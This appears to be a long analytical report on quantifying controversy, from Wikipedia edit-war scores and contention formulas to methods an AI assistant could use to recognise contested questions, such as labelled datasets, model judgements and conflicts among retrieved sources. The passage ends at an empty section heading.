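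C = k/(k − 1) × Σ g_i g_j

Here k is the number of views and g_i is the share of people who hold view i. The sum covers every ordered pair of different views, so with two views it includes both g_1 g_2 and g_2 g_1. The factor k/(k − 1) makes the highest score 1, which occurs when all views have equal support.

In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 51.9% of UK voters chose to leave and 48.1% to remain. The sum is 2 × 0.519 × 0.481, or about 0.499. With two views, this is multiplied by a factor of 2, so C is about 1.00, almost the maximum. In an invented survey in which 97% of experts accept a finding and 3% reject it, the sum is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.058, and C is about 0.12. The score rises quickly as the minority grows, reaching 0.36 at a split of 90% to 10%.

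Contention in one part of a population can be very different from contention in the whole. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, the referendum had a contention of only 0.16. Contention also depends on whether the population includes people without a stated view. The 2016 US presidential election had a contention of 0.89 among voters, but 0.31 when the researchers included the estimated 41.1% of eligible people who did not vote and counted them as conflicting with nobody.

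The comparison between the public and scientists uses two 2014 Pew Research Center surveys. One asked 2,002 US adults about 13 scientific issues, and the other asked about 3,700 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Contention over offshore drilling, fracking and biofuel was similar in the two groups, but contention over evolution, climate change and the use of animals in research was much higher among the public.

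Evolution had the largest gap. Among the scientists, 98% said that humans and other living things had evolved over time, while 31% of US adults said that living things had always existed in their present form. If everyone else in each group held the opposite view, contention would be about 0.08 among the scientists and 0.86 among the public.

The survey of scientists is only a rough measure of expert disagreement, because most of the association's members are not specialists in evolution or the climate. Some of the questions also involved values, such as whether parents should be able to refuse vaccines for their children and whether animals should be used in research. Scientists' agreement on such questions does not settle them the way evidence settles whether species evolved.

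Still, the gap is a reason not to dismiss the edit wars over global warming as a false alarm. Someone who asks about climate change will probably hear people reject the scientific conclusion, and may want to know that the public is divided while scientists largely agree. Wilson and Likens similarly suggest that software might one day flag highly disputed Wikipedia pages so that people read them more critically, though their main concern was that the text of such pages could change within seconds.

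On this view, the M score correctly detects a public dispute, and the assistant errs only if it presents that dispute as one among scientists. This is a good reason to tell the user about the dispute, though how much space to give it is a separate decision. But an assistant cannot tell from reverts whether experts agree. Editors fought bitterly over both global warming and circumcision, and the assistant would need evidence from outside the edit history to know how much specialists disagree about each. The argument also doesn't help with the list of wrestling employees.

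To deal with trivial disputes, Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan added a second measure in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*: *importance*, the share of a population that a topic affects. Their example of a trivial dispute is a photograph of a dress that spread online in 2015 because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. In an online poll, its contention was 0.88, not far below that of the vote on leaving the European Union, but the dress had almost no effect on the world. They multiply contention by importance to get a controversy score. In an invented example, a topic with a contention of 0.9 that affects 1% of people scores 0.009, while one with a contention of 0.6 that affects half of them scores 0.3.

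They tested the idea on Wikipedia, treating its editors as the population. They estimated contention from conflicts between pairs of editors, and importance from the share of all editors who had changed the article. The test included 1,551 controversial articles, which came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and an earlier set that people had labelled.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| M score | 0.649 |
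| Contention | 0.649 |
| M score × importance | 0.630 |
| Contention × importance | 0.660 |

Adding importance slightly improved the contention score but made the M score worse, perhaps because M already includes a count of editors. All four scores were weak. Even the best would rank a random controversial article above a random uncontroversial one only about two times in three.

The number of people who edit an article is also a poor measure of how many people its subject affects. The list of wrestling employees must have attracted many editors to reach the top ten, so measuring importance this way would do little to lower its score. Many of the test's labels came from Wikipedia's own list, so the test mainly compared one record of editors' disputes with another and could not show whether either matches disagreement among the public or experts.

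## How live user questions differ from encyclopedia articles

Suppose one user asks an AI assistant when a state passed its abortion law, and another asks whether abortion should be legal. A program that matches questions to Wikipedia articles could send both to the same article and give them the same controversy score. The first question needs only a date, but the second has several defensible answers. Because the scores are identical, any score threshold for presenting several views would treat both questions the same way, so either the first user gets an unwanted debate or the second may get only one side.

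Follow-up questions are harder still. After learning the date of the law, a user might ask, "Was that the right decision?" That message doesn't identify an article, so the program has to work out the subject from earlier messages. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), a study of 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, found that political subjects are more common in long conversations. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, 2.6% of conversations with a single user message were political, compared with 12.4% of those with 11 or more. Part of the increase arises because Zu counted a conversation as political if any message in it was, so longer conversations had more chances to be counted.

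### Questions that assume a false claim

A user's question can assume a false claim, as "How does MMR cause autism?" does. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues use this example to ask whether a search engine should correct the user or simply provide what the user is looking for. A controversy detector could match the question to an article about vaccines and autism and correctly report a public dispute, but it would not identify the false assumption. If the assistant then presented several views on how the vaccine causes autism, all of them would be wrong. "How did researchers show that MMR does not cause autism?" would probably match the same article, even though its assumption is true.

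False assumptions are fairly common in user questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from WildChat and found that about 13 relied on a false assumption. The sample is small, so the true share could be between about 8% and 21%.

An assistant that checks every assumption before answering may reject true ones. When Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash assumptions from questions about cancer and let it search the web, it recognised 96 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts from Wikidata, recognising 281 of 300 false assumptions and accepting 229 of 300 true ones.

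Suppose 100 ordinary questions each contain one assumption, and 13 of those assumptions are false. Even at the Wikidata rates, which were the better result, the model would correct 12 of the 13 but also "correct" about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be wrong. When the researchers weighted their results by the 13% estimate, just asking a model to answer the question worked better overall than any method designed to catch false assumptions. Newer models may check facts more reliably, but the test shows that a detector can do well on a set of difficult questions and still make the average answer worse.

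### What the user wants the assistant to do

Unlike a detector for encyclopedia articles, an assistant has reason to consider what the user wants, because requests about the same subject can call for very different answers. If a student asks for a speech to open a school debate in favour of lowering the voting age, a one-sided speech is the right answer. If a student's homework is to summarise the arguments for and against nuclear power, the request already covers both sides, so a warning that the subject is controversial adds nothing.

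Zu used a language model to sort 248,935 political messages by purpose:

| What the user wanted | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Help with writing or editing | 13.0% |
| A summary, translation or other processing of a document | 11.8% |
| To express an opinion or argue | 9.4% |
| Other purposes, such as legal help or mobilising voters | just over 1% |

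About a quarter of the messages asked the assistant to work on a text. Someone who wants an immigration form translated doesn't need a survey of opinions on immigration, but a detector based only on subject would flag the request.

The largest group is the least informative here because it includes both requests for the date of a law and requests to explain whether the law is fair, and Zu did not count them separately. The categories are also approximate. When both the human coders and the model considered a message political, the model chose the same purpose as the humans about 64% of the time.

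Many messages to assistants are not questions. Zu quotes an OpenAI study of ChatGPT in which 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to do a task, and 11% were mainly a way for users to express themselves.

Requests for personal advice can be about contested subjects. Circumcision is the subject of one of the most disputed articles in English Wikipedia, so a warning based on the article's M score would be useful when parents ask whether to have their son circumcised. But the parents may care more about their son's health or their religion than about how people disagree on the subject.

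Other requests for advice carry dangers unrelated to controversy. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 health questions from a Reddit forum in which the doctor who replied had to correct an assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to get a splinter out of her red toe, when she needs to see a doctor immediately. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then gave her steps for dealing with it anyway. Wikipedia's edit histories could not have revealed the problem, because her mistaken assumption was about her own toe.

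### Questions that match no article

A town may be bitterly divided over whether to close its main street to cars. If a resident asks an assistant about the plan, the closest Wikipedia article may be a general one about pedestrian streets, with few edit disputes. The detector would label the question uncontested, and nothing in its output would show that it had scored the wrong subject.

Local and practical questions may be common. In WildChat, government services made up 18.7% of political conversations, while elections and voting made up 4.8%. A user who asks whether a housing office was right to reject an application needs the local rules and the details of the case, and Wikipedia is unlikely to have either.

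A matching article may also lack the evidence the detector needs. When Jang and colleagues matched web pages to articles, none of the articles had a dispute tag, so the score based on tags was no better than guessing.

### Old quarrels and new ones

Users usually want to know how things stand now, but the M score adds up an article's whole history. The growth of M is a better guide, and Yasseri and colleagues used it to detect current conflict. Outside events can restart a dispute at any time. On a graph of the M score for Michael Jackson's article, they marked his death and his acquittal after a five-month trial. Because nobody can predict such events, they classified articles by how M grew with each edit instead of with each day. A program smoothed the growth curve, then located periods of rapid growth, which they treated as wars, and periods of almost no growth, which they treated as consensus.

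Editors settled their dispute over the article about the cartoons of Muhammad in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*. The article on Iran alternated between edit wars and peace, while "Anarchism" and "Barack Obama" never had even a temporary peace. Few articles with an M score above 1,000 alternated like the one on Iran. In most, editors either settled the dispute or kept fighting without a break.

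For articles that reached a consensus, the researchers found that a Gompertz function, a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off, described M well:

M(n) = M_∞ × e^(b × e^(c × n))

Here n is the number of edits and M_∞ is the value at which M levels off. The constants b and c are both negative. b sets how far along the curve the article starts, and c sets how quickly the dispute settles.

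In an invented example, M_∞ is 10,000, b is −5 and c is −0.001. M rises by about 3,490 between 1,000 and 2,000 edits, from about 1,590 to 5,080. Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, it rises by only about 210, from about 9,670 to 9,880. An assistant that relied on the total value of M would consider the article most disputed at the end, when the edit war had almost stopped.

The M score understates new disputes because it weights each pair of opponents by the smaller of their edit counts on the article, and nobody has made many edits to an article that is a day old. Suppose that four editors have made 12, 10, 9 and 8 edits to a new article and that each has reverted all the others. The six pairs have weights of 10, 9, 8, 9, 8 and 8. The score leaves out the top pair, so the sum is 42, and multiplying by four editors gives 168. That is far below the usual cut-off of 1,000, even though all four are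 fighting one another. If each had made ten times as many edits, the same reverts would give a score of 1,680.

A detector that relies on edit wars may receive the most contested questions when its scores are least up to date, because users' conversations can change as soon as news breaks. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 US presidential election. Among US users, the share of conversations about politics rose by 3.9 percentage points, and the share of political conversations in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points. Outside the United States, the share of conversations about politics rose by 1 point, and position-taking showed no clear change. The size of the rise in political conversations depended on how Zu defined politics, but the rise in position-taking was consistent across several definitions.

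### What Wikipedia's live data contains

Developers could follow new disputes by monitoring Wikipedia edits in real time. Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, streams every change. It names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral AI among the companies that rely on it.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists the fields in each record. They include the article's text, the edit summary, information about the editor, the page's protection status, counts of some maintenance tags, and a flag for breaking news. They also include three scores, one for the risk that editors will revert the change and two for the article's references, but no controversy score.

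The revert risk is a poor substitute. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes it as a score for detecting vandalism. It applies to a single edit, so an obscenity in the article on tigers could score higher than a sincere change to the article on abortion. In one sample record, a bot's edit reformatting a link had a revert risk of 16%.

The count of point-of-view tags is closer to what an assistant needs, because editors use these tags to mark articles they consider unbalanced. The count covered only English Wikipedia when the service introduced it. The breaking-news flag identifies articles about major news events that are likely to change often, but frequent editing is a poor sign of conflict. Yasseri and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between M and the average time between edits.

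A company could calculate M itself, but not from the live records alone. The calculation uses the number of edits each person has made to the article, while the record appears to give the editor's total across Wikipedia. The record gives only an identifier and a length for the previous version. The company would have to combine the live records with a downloaded edit history, then keep its own list of who had reverted whom. It would also have to interpret the result, since Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* explains that the service's own signals are not judgements about accuracy or truth.

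### The language of the question

The same question can also get a different answer in another language. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models who invented or discovered 21 things with rival claimants from different countries, such as the radio and insulin. They asked in twelve languages, repeated each question five times, and got 75,896 usable answers. Some questions were open, such as "Who invented the radio?", and others named two candidates.

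The models usually mentioned the dispute. About 60% of answers presented the credit as an open question, 35% favoured one person but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and fewer than 5% gave a single name as settled fact. But the people they mentioned depended on the language:

| Person and invention | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
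| Alexander Popov, radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng, printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont, airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci, telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers, airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

Across all the disputes, asking in the language associated with a person's claim raised the odds of the answer naming that person by about 80%, after the researchers adjusted for answer length and other factors. The language could make little difference for people whom the models almost always named, such as the Wright brothers. As a check, the researchers included the dispute over magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants are all associated with English, and found little or no effect of language.

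Models also gave a single name as settled fact more often when the question was open (11.2% of answers) than when it named two candidates (3.1%). Users who already know about a second candidate are therefore more likely to hear about the dispute than users who don't.

Guey and colleagues could not tell whether the language of the question or the language of the answer caused the difference, because the models replied in the user's language 99.2% of the time. Language models did all the labelling. Two of them agreed in 98.4% of cases on which people an answer named, but no human checked a sample of the labels. Nine of the twelve languages were European, and only one dispute had a main claimant associated with Chinese.

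Wikipedia's language editions have different edit wars, so a detector that used the edition in the user's language might flag a question in Russian and miss it in English, even when the question deserves the same warning in every language. The length of Wikipedia articles would not help predict which names a model leaves out. When the researchers added the length of each person's article in the question's language to their analysis, the effect of language hardly changed.

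### How many warnings would be right

Contested questions may be a small minority of what users ask, so even a fairly accurate detector could give mostly false warnings. Its precision depends on three numbers:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall, and f is the share of uncontested questions that the detector wrongly flags.

Suppose 5% of questions are contested, or 50 in every 1,000. In the 2012 comparison by Sepehri Rad and Barbosa, the structure classifier correctly labeled 86% of controversial articles and 83% of the others. At those rates, it would flag 43 of the 50 contested questions and about 162 of the other 950, for a precision of 21%. The M score correctly labeled 55% of controversial articles and 76% of the others, so it would flag about 28 contested questions and 228 others, for a precision of 11%.

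The 5% is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured the share of contested questions in a large chat log, but two studies have measured the share of political conversations. Zu found 3.3% in WildChat and 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat, which comes mostly from a website where people compare models. The share was 18.7% in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to make public. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different classifier and found that 1,493 (3.5%) of 42,300 WildChat conversations with users in the United States were political.

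If the share of contested questions were the same as each of these figures, the precision would be:

| Source of the base rate | Base rate | Structure classifier | M score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 5.0% | 21% | 11% |
| Zu, WildChat | 3.3% | 15% | 7% |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, US WildChat | 3.5% | 16% | 8% |
| Zu, LMSYS-Chat | 3.9% | 17% | 9% |
| Zu, ShareChat | 18.7% | 54% | 35% |

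The ShareChat figure is the least typical of ordinary use, because people are more likely to share conversations they think will interest others. The other figures also come from unusual users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat's creators collected it through free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for people who work with machine learning, and that heavy users dominate the dataset. Some of the data is also old. LMSYS-Chat covers only April to August 2023, though Zu's other two collections end in 2025.

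Many political questions have one answer, and questions about religion or alternative medicine can be contested without being political. If only a tenth of the political conversations in LMSYS-Chat included a contested question, and no other conversations did, the base rate would be about 0.4%. The structure classifier's precision would then be 2%, and the M score's 1%.

The base rate also varies between groups of users. In WildChat, 5.8% of conversations from sub-Saharan Africa were political, compared with 2.3% from North America. If those were the shares of contested questions, the same structure classifier would have a precision of 24% for the first group and 11% for the second.

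The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because Sepehri Rad and Barbosa measured them on articles. Matching questions to articles would add errors that their test did not include. But a question about a recipe or a spreadsheet may be much easier to recognise as uncontested than the featured articles in their test.

A classifier's error rate can depend heavily on the messages used to test it. On a test set of 3,000 messages, Zu's classifier wrongly labelled 20.7% of the non-political ones as political. That error rate must have been much lower in WildChat as a whole, where it labelled only 3.3% of all conversations political. The test set presumably contained far more borderline messages than ordinary use does.

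A detector for live questions would need a similar improvement. If 3.9% of questions are contested and the detector catches 86% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about 3.5% of uncontested questions for at least half its warnings to be right. The structure classifier wrongly flagged 17% of uncontroversial articles.

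## Detecting contested questions from their wording and from retrieved sources

A detector that starts from the question doesn't have to find a matching Wikipedia article. It can also distinguish a question about the date of an abortion law from one about whether abortion should be legal. It can learn from questions people have labelled, use a language model's judgement, or look for conflict among the documents an assistant retrieves before it answers.

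### Datasets of labelled questions

Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues (2023), in *DELPHI*, collected labels for 29,201 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. Five annotators rated how likely each question was to provoke strong emotion in the general public and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions about it. The 2,281 questions (7.8%) that averaged at least 4.0 on both ratings were counted as controversial.

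"Does God exist?" is controversial under this definition, but "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" is not, because people disagree about it without much emotion. The definition would also exclude physicists' dispute over quantum mechanics, but it could include the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The instructions asked about the public in the "Western world", and the annotators were native English speakers who had lived for much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe. The labels therefore record what these annotators believed about disagreement among that public.

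The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.35 for both ratings. The work took more than 5,000 hours, about ten minutes per question. Sun and colleagues suggest giving each label an expiry date because controversies change.

ControversialQA (2024) takes its labels from votes on Reddit, a discussion website, instead of from annotators. Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, explain the idea behind such labels, which is that a controversial post attracts substantial numbers of both positive and negative reactions. They stress that a post can be controversial in one community and not in another. Votes are easy to collect and can come from far more than five people. But Reddit users vote on posts rather than on the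 questions themselves, so a rude answer to an uncontested question can also divide them.

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combined DELPHI's controversial questions with others from an existing dataset and the web, and kept 2,941. For each question, GPT-4 extracted several points of view from web documents, and three annotators checked whether each one matched the documents and addressed the question. Their agreement was fairly high (kappas of 0.66 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect), but these scores don't measure agreement on whether the questions are debatable.

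The researchers then measured how often models' answers acknowledged a debate. GPT-4o did so in 95% or 98% of its answers, depending on which model judged them, and Qwen2 0.5B did so in 79% or 84%. These are 2024 models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. A rerun would reveal little about false alarms, because every question in the test is supposed to be debatable, so a model that called everything debatable would get a perfect score.

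Xu and colleagues warn that developers could use their measure to build models that present settled facts as open debates. One of their own examples shows how easily this can happen, since its points of view on the question "How do crop circles form?" include both natural phenomena and signs left by extraterrestrials.

### Asking a language model whether a question is contested

DELPHI contains evidence about false alarms. Sun and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 rate how controversial 483,007 Quora questions were on a scale of 1 to 5. They then sent annotators about a third of the questions rated 4 or 5 and less than 2% of the others.

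| GPT-3.5's rating | Questions with this rating | Share of the sample that annotators found controversial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,616 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 199,373 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 112,713 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 51,633 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 20,646 | 12.0% |

Applying these shares to all the rated questions gives an estimate that about 2.7% were controversial. An assistant that flagged every question rated 4 or 5 would have caught about half of the controversial ones, but only 9% of the questions it flagged would have been controversial. The estimate is rough because it relies on 84 controversial questions among those rated 3 or below. The annotators' standard for controversy was also strict, so some of the wrongly flagged questions must have come close to meeting it.

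GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a comparable test of current ones is hard to find. The closest is in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes "consensus" issues, which have a broadly accepted legal, scientific or ethical standard, from "pluralism" issues, which have none. It also records whether an issue is global or regional. An answer on a consensus issue should keep to the accepted standard, while an answer on a pluralism issue should not leave out important perspectives. This distinction separates the MMR vaccine from abortion, which DELPHI's definition does not. But a regional consensus can be just what the local law requires, even if many people there reject it.

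Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages and found that accuracy varied widely by language and subject. Their test is about whether an answer is appropriate, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model can recognise a contested question.

Researchers already use models to judge whether questions are sensitive. *Who Defines "Best"?*, a 2026 study of model leaderboards, used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini to decide whether users' prompts were politically sensitive. *Argument Collapse* (2026) used a prompt to rate the sensitivity of debate questions as low, medium or high, and defined high sensitivity partly by whether models are known to refuse or hedge. That definition suits a study of how models behave, but it would be circular for an assistant to use it to decide when to hedge.

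### Measuring how much the answers vary

Instead of asking for a judgement, a developer can put the same question to a model several times and compare the answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a measure called semantic entropy. A program groups answers that have the same meaning and calculates:

SE = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada four times and answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is about 1.04 using natural logarithms. If all four answers agreed, the entropy would be zero.

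The capital of Canada is not contested, and all four answers are wrong. High entropy means the model is guessing. On abortion, a model might explain every time that people disagree, which would give an entropy near zero. The 2026 paper also notes that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when uncertain.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a model to predict when people will disagree about how to label a text. In one, the model directly estimated what share of people would apply a label, such as "hate speech". In the other, it chose the most likely label ten times, and the researchers counted the results. In 95% of the paired comparisons, the direct estimate was better at identifying the texts that divided people.

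They also found a weakness in reasoning models, which developers train on problems with one checkable answer. On the texts that divided people most, these models predicted the split better than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. The finding matters because most leading models are now trained this way, but the models in the study date from early 2025 or before. The tasks were to label hate speech and emotions and to choose between chatbot answers, which may be quite different from recognising a contested question.

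Comparing different models is more promising than sampling one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided human annotators. *MillStone* (2025) shows that sampling a single model can make a contested question look settled. On whether to keep the US penny, Llama 3.1 8B took one side in 100% of its answers, while Claude Opus 4 took that side in 1.1%. On gun control, two models from the same company took the same side in 98.9% and 14.4% of their answers.

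### What a model treats as settled

Models can also agree because they share a bias. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites repeated findings that most leading models lean left of centre, and therefore uses models from several companies to judge neutrality. If nearly all models lean the same way on a question, their agreement is weak evidence that the public or experts agree.

The bias extends to questions of cause and effect. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) found that models were more accurate on contested economic questions when the correct answer favoured one ideological side. Its discussion gives the example of a model predicting that a higher minimum wage will sustain employment. A user would probably take this prediction as a summary of the evidence, even if it came from the model's bias. The bias could also keep a model from detecting that economists disagree.

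Hedging is a biased signal too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models on 14 political topics in 16 languages. On average, every model hedged the con side more than the pro side, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The gap appeared in all 16 languages and ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points. A detector that counted hedges could therefore rate the same question as more or less contested depending on which side the user asked about.

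*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how three models responded to users who expressed scepticism about science. The sceptical wording did not lead any of them to give false balance on settled science, and Llama asserted the scientific consensus almost three times as often. But a model that becomes more assertive whenever a user is sceptical could do the same on a question where the sceptic has a point.

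### Sorting conflicts among retrieved documents

Many assistants search the web before answering, but search results often conflict even when a question has one answer. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of questions even though the questions were unambiguous. An assistant that presented several views whenever its sources differed would do so far too often.

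*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts conflicts between retrieved sources by cause and gives a suitable response for each. Its dataset contains 458 queries, with an average of about nine search results each. Two annotators classified every case independently and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

| Relation between the documents | Example | Suitable response | Queries |
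|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Use the latest figure | 62 |
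| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source | 5 |

Annotators distinguished complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. By this test, sources that call Chopin "Polish" and sources that call him "Polish-French" are probably complementary, while the two readings of his letters conflict.

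Models named the right category for 53% to 65% of the queries. Always choosing "no conflict" would have been right 35% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

Sorting queries by category improved the answers, even when the sorting was imperfect. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode responded suitably to only 36% of the queries with conflicting opinions. It often gave a single view, or several but strongly favoured one. When it first predicted the category, the figure rose to 73%, and when the researchers supplied the correct category, it reached 88%. The model could write a suitable answer but often failed to recognise that a query involved conflicting opinions.

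Predicting the category reduced the share of suitable answers to queries without conflict from 78% to 75%, a difference of about six queries that may be due to chance. If the drop is real and we ignore the other categories, the method improves answers overall only when more than about 9% of questions involve conflicting opinions. At DELPHI's estimated base rate of 2.7%, it would make the average answer slightly worse.

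The misinformation category matters most for avoiding false balance, but it has only five queries. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines had already removed most false sources from the top results. The study therefore provides almost no evidence of how well a model distinguishes a refuted claim from a serious minority view.

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) defines a yes-or-no question as debatable only if the documents contain opposing views that are equally valid, which excludes "Is the earth flat?". Its system, which uses a separate model instance to read each document, identified whether a passage supported yes or no with 80% accuracy. But the system starts with a debatable question, so someone else has to decide whether the opposing views are equally valid.

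### How ConflictScore works

Liu and colleagues look for conflict in individual claims. Their program uses a language model to break an answer into short factual claims. It then compares each claim with each document behind the answer and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

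The program calculates two scores. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims with conflicting evidence. ConflictScore-Ratio measures how strong the opposition is:

CS-R = average over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim, and D⁻ is the number that contradict it. In a hypothetical answer with four claims, six documents support the first claim and two contradict it. Five support the second and five contradict it. The other two claims have supporting documents and no contradicting ones. The ratios are 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0, so CS-R, their average, is about 0.19. The count score is 0.5 because two of the four claims have conflicting evidence.

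Lower scores are better, because the aim is to find answers that ignore a conflict. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. If some sources recommend vaccination for everyone and others make exceptions for severe allergies, the claim "everyone should get vaccinated" has conflicting evidence, but all the sources can support a claim that mentions the exceptions.

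To test the labelling, the researchers assembled 2,293 claims with documents, of which 1,280 had conflicting evidence. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the program had a precision of 98% and a recall of 90%. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well. The researchers read 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the test's labels.

Most of this test is easier than an assistant's task. More than half the claims come from datasets in which people or models had altered documents to include false statements. For most claims without conflict, the researchers combined one supporting document with two random documents about other questions. Only the 434 claims from ConflictingQA, a dataset of controversial questions with real web pages, resemble what an assistant would face, and just 79 of those had no conflict.

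| Model | Conflicts found in ConflictingQA | Claims without conflict wrongly flagged | Precision if 5% of claims had conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 16% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 14% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 29% | 15% |

The last column applies the error rates to the 5% base rate assumed earlier for user questions. At that rate, the structure classifier for Wikipedia articles had a precision of 21%, and these models from 2025 and 2026 do little better on this small sample. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because even the claims without conflict came from questions chosen to be contentious. Claims about recipes or spreadsheets should cause fewer false alarms.

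Liu and colleagues also had models write short reports from conflicting documents. In GPT-5.4-mini's reports, 51% of claims had conflicting evidence. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered this only to 50%, and the same instructions raised Qwen3-32B's figure from 54% to 56%. The researchers suspect the scoring is partly responsible. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the scoring program may treat these as two separate claims, each with conflicting evidence. A passage that followed Wikipedia's neutrality policy could therefore get a bad score.

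The score can also help a model revise its answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it was given the detected conflicts and answered again. An ordinary instruction to consider the evidence raised accuracy to 86.8% on its own, about half of that gain.

ConflictScore's main weakness is that it gives every document equal weight, so ten websites that repeat a refuted claim about vaccines count ten times as much as one careful review. In one failure, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several documents wrongly stated that chewing it was illegal too. The researchers first tried to fix this by having a model assess how trustworthy the documents were, but accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

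### Comparison with edit-history scores

| | Edit history | Labelled questions | A model's judgement | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Subjects with a much-edited Wikipedia article | Labelled questions and similar ones | Any question | Questions with relevant documents online |
| Freshness | New edits count at once, but M starts low | Labels age until people replace them | Limited by training data, unless the model searches | As recent as the search results |
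| Cost | Low per question once a program has processed the edit histories | About ten minutes of human work per question in DELPHI | One extra request, or about ten for sampling | A search and many comparisons |
| Openness to inspection | Anyone can trace a score to particular reverts | Anyone can read published labels, but not always the reasons | A model can give reasons, but they may not explain its verdict | Users can read the documents |
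| Ease of manipulation | A few persistent editors can raise a score | Hard for outsiders, but the choice of annotators matters | Training and the user's wording can change the verdict | Anyone can publish pages and try to make them rank highly |

Retrieved documents are the best of these signals for deciding how to answer a particular question, because they contain the competing claims and the reasons for them. Search rarely fails to find relevant documents. Cattan and colleagues discarded only 18 of 476 queries for this reason, although they chose the queries from existing datasets. Dori-Hacohen and Allan's method for web pages, by contrast, needs a similar Wikipedia article with a useful score, and a question about a town's main street may not have one.

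Checking an answer against retrieved documents is slow. With 20 claims and ten documents, it takes 200 comparisons, and Liu and colleagues needed about 9.7 seconds to check a single claim with Claude Haiku 4.5. An assistant could save time by running the check only when the model quickly judges that the question might be contested.

Edit history records arguments between people, so a model's political leaning cannot affect it as it can affect the model's own judgement. If a model treats an economic question as settled but editors have spent the past month fighting over the relevant article, the assistant has a reason to search more widely. The reverts don't show whether the editors or the model has the better case.

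### A test that nobody seems to have run

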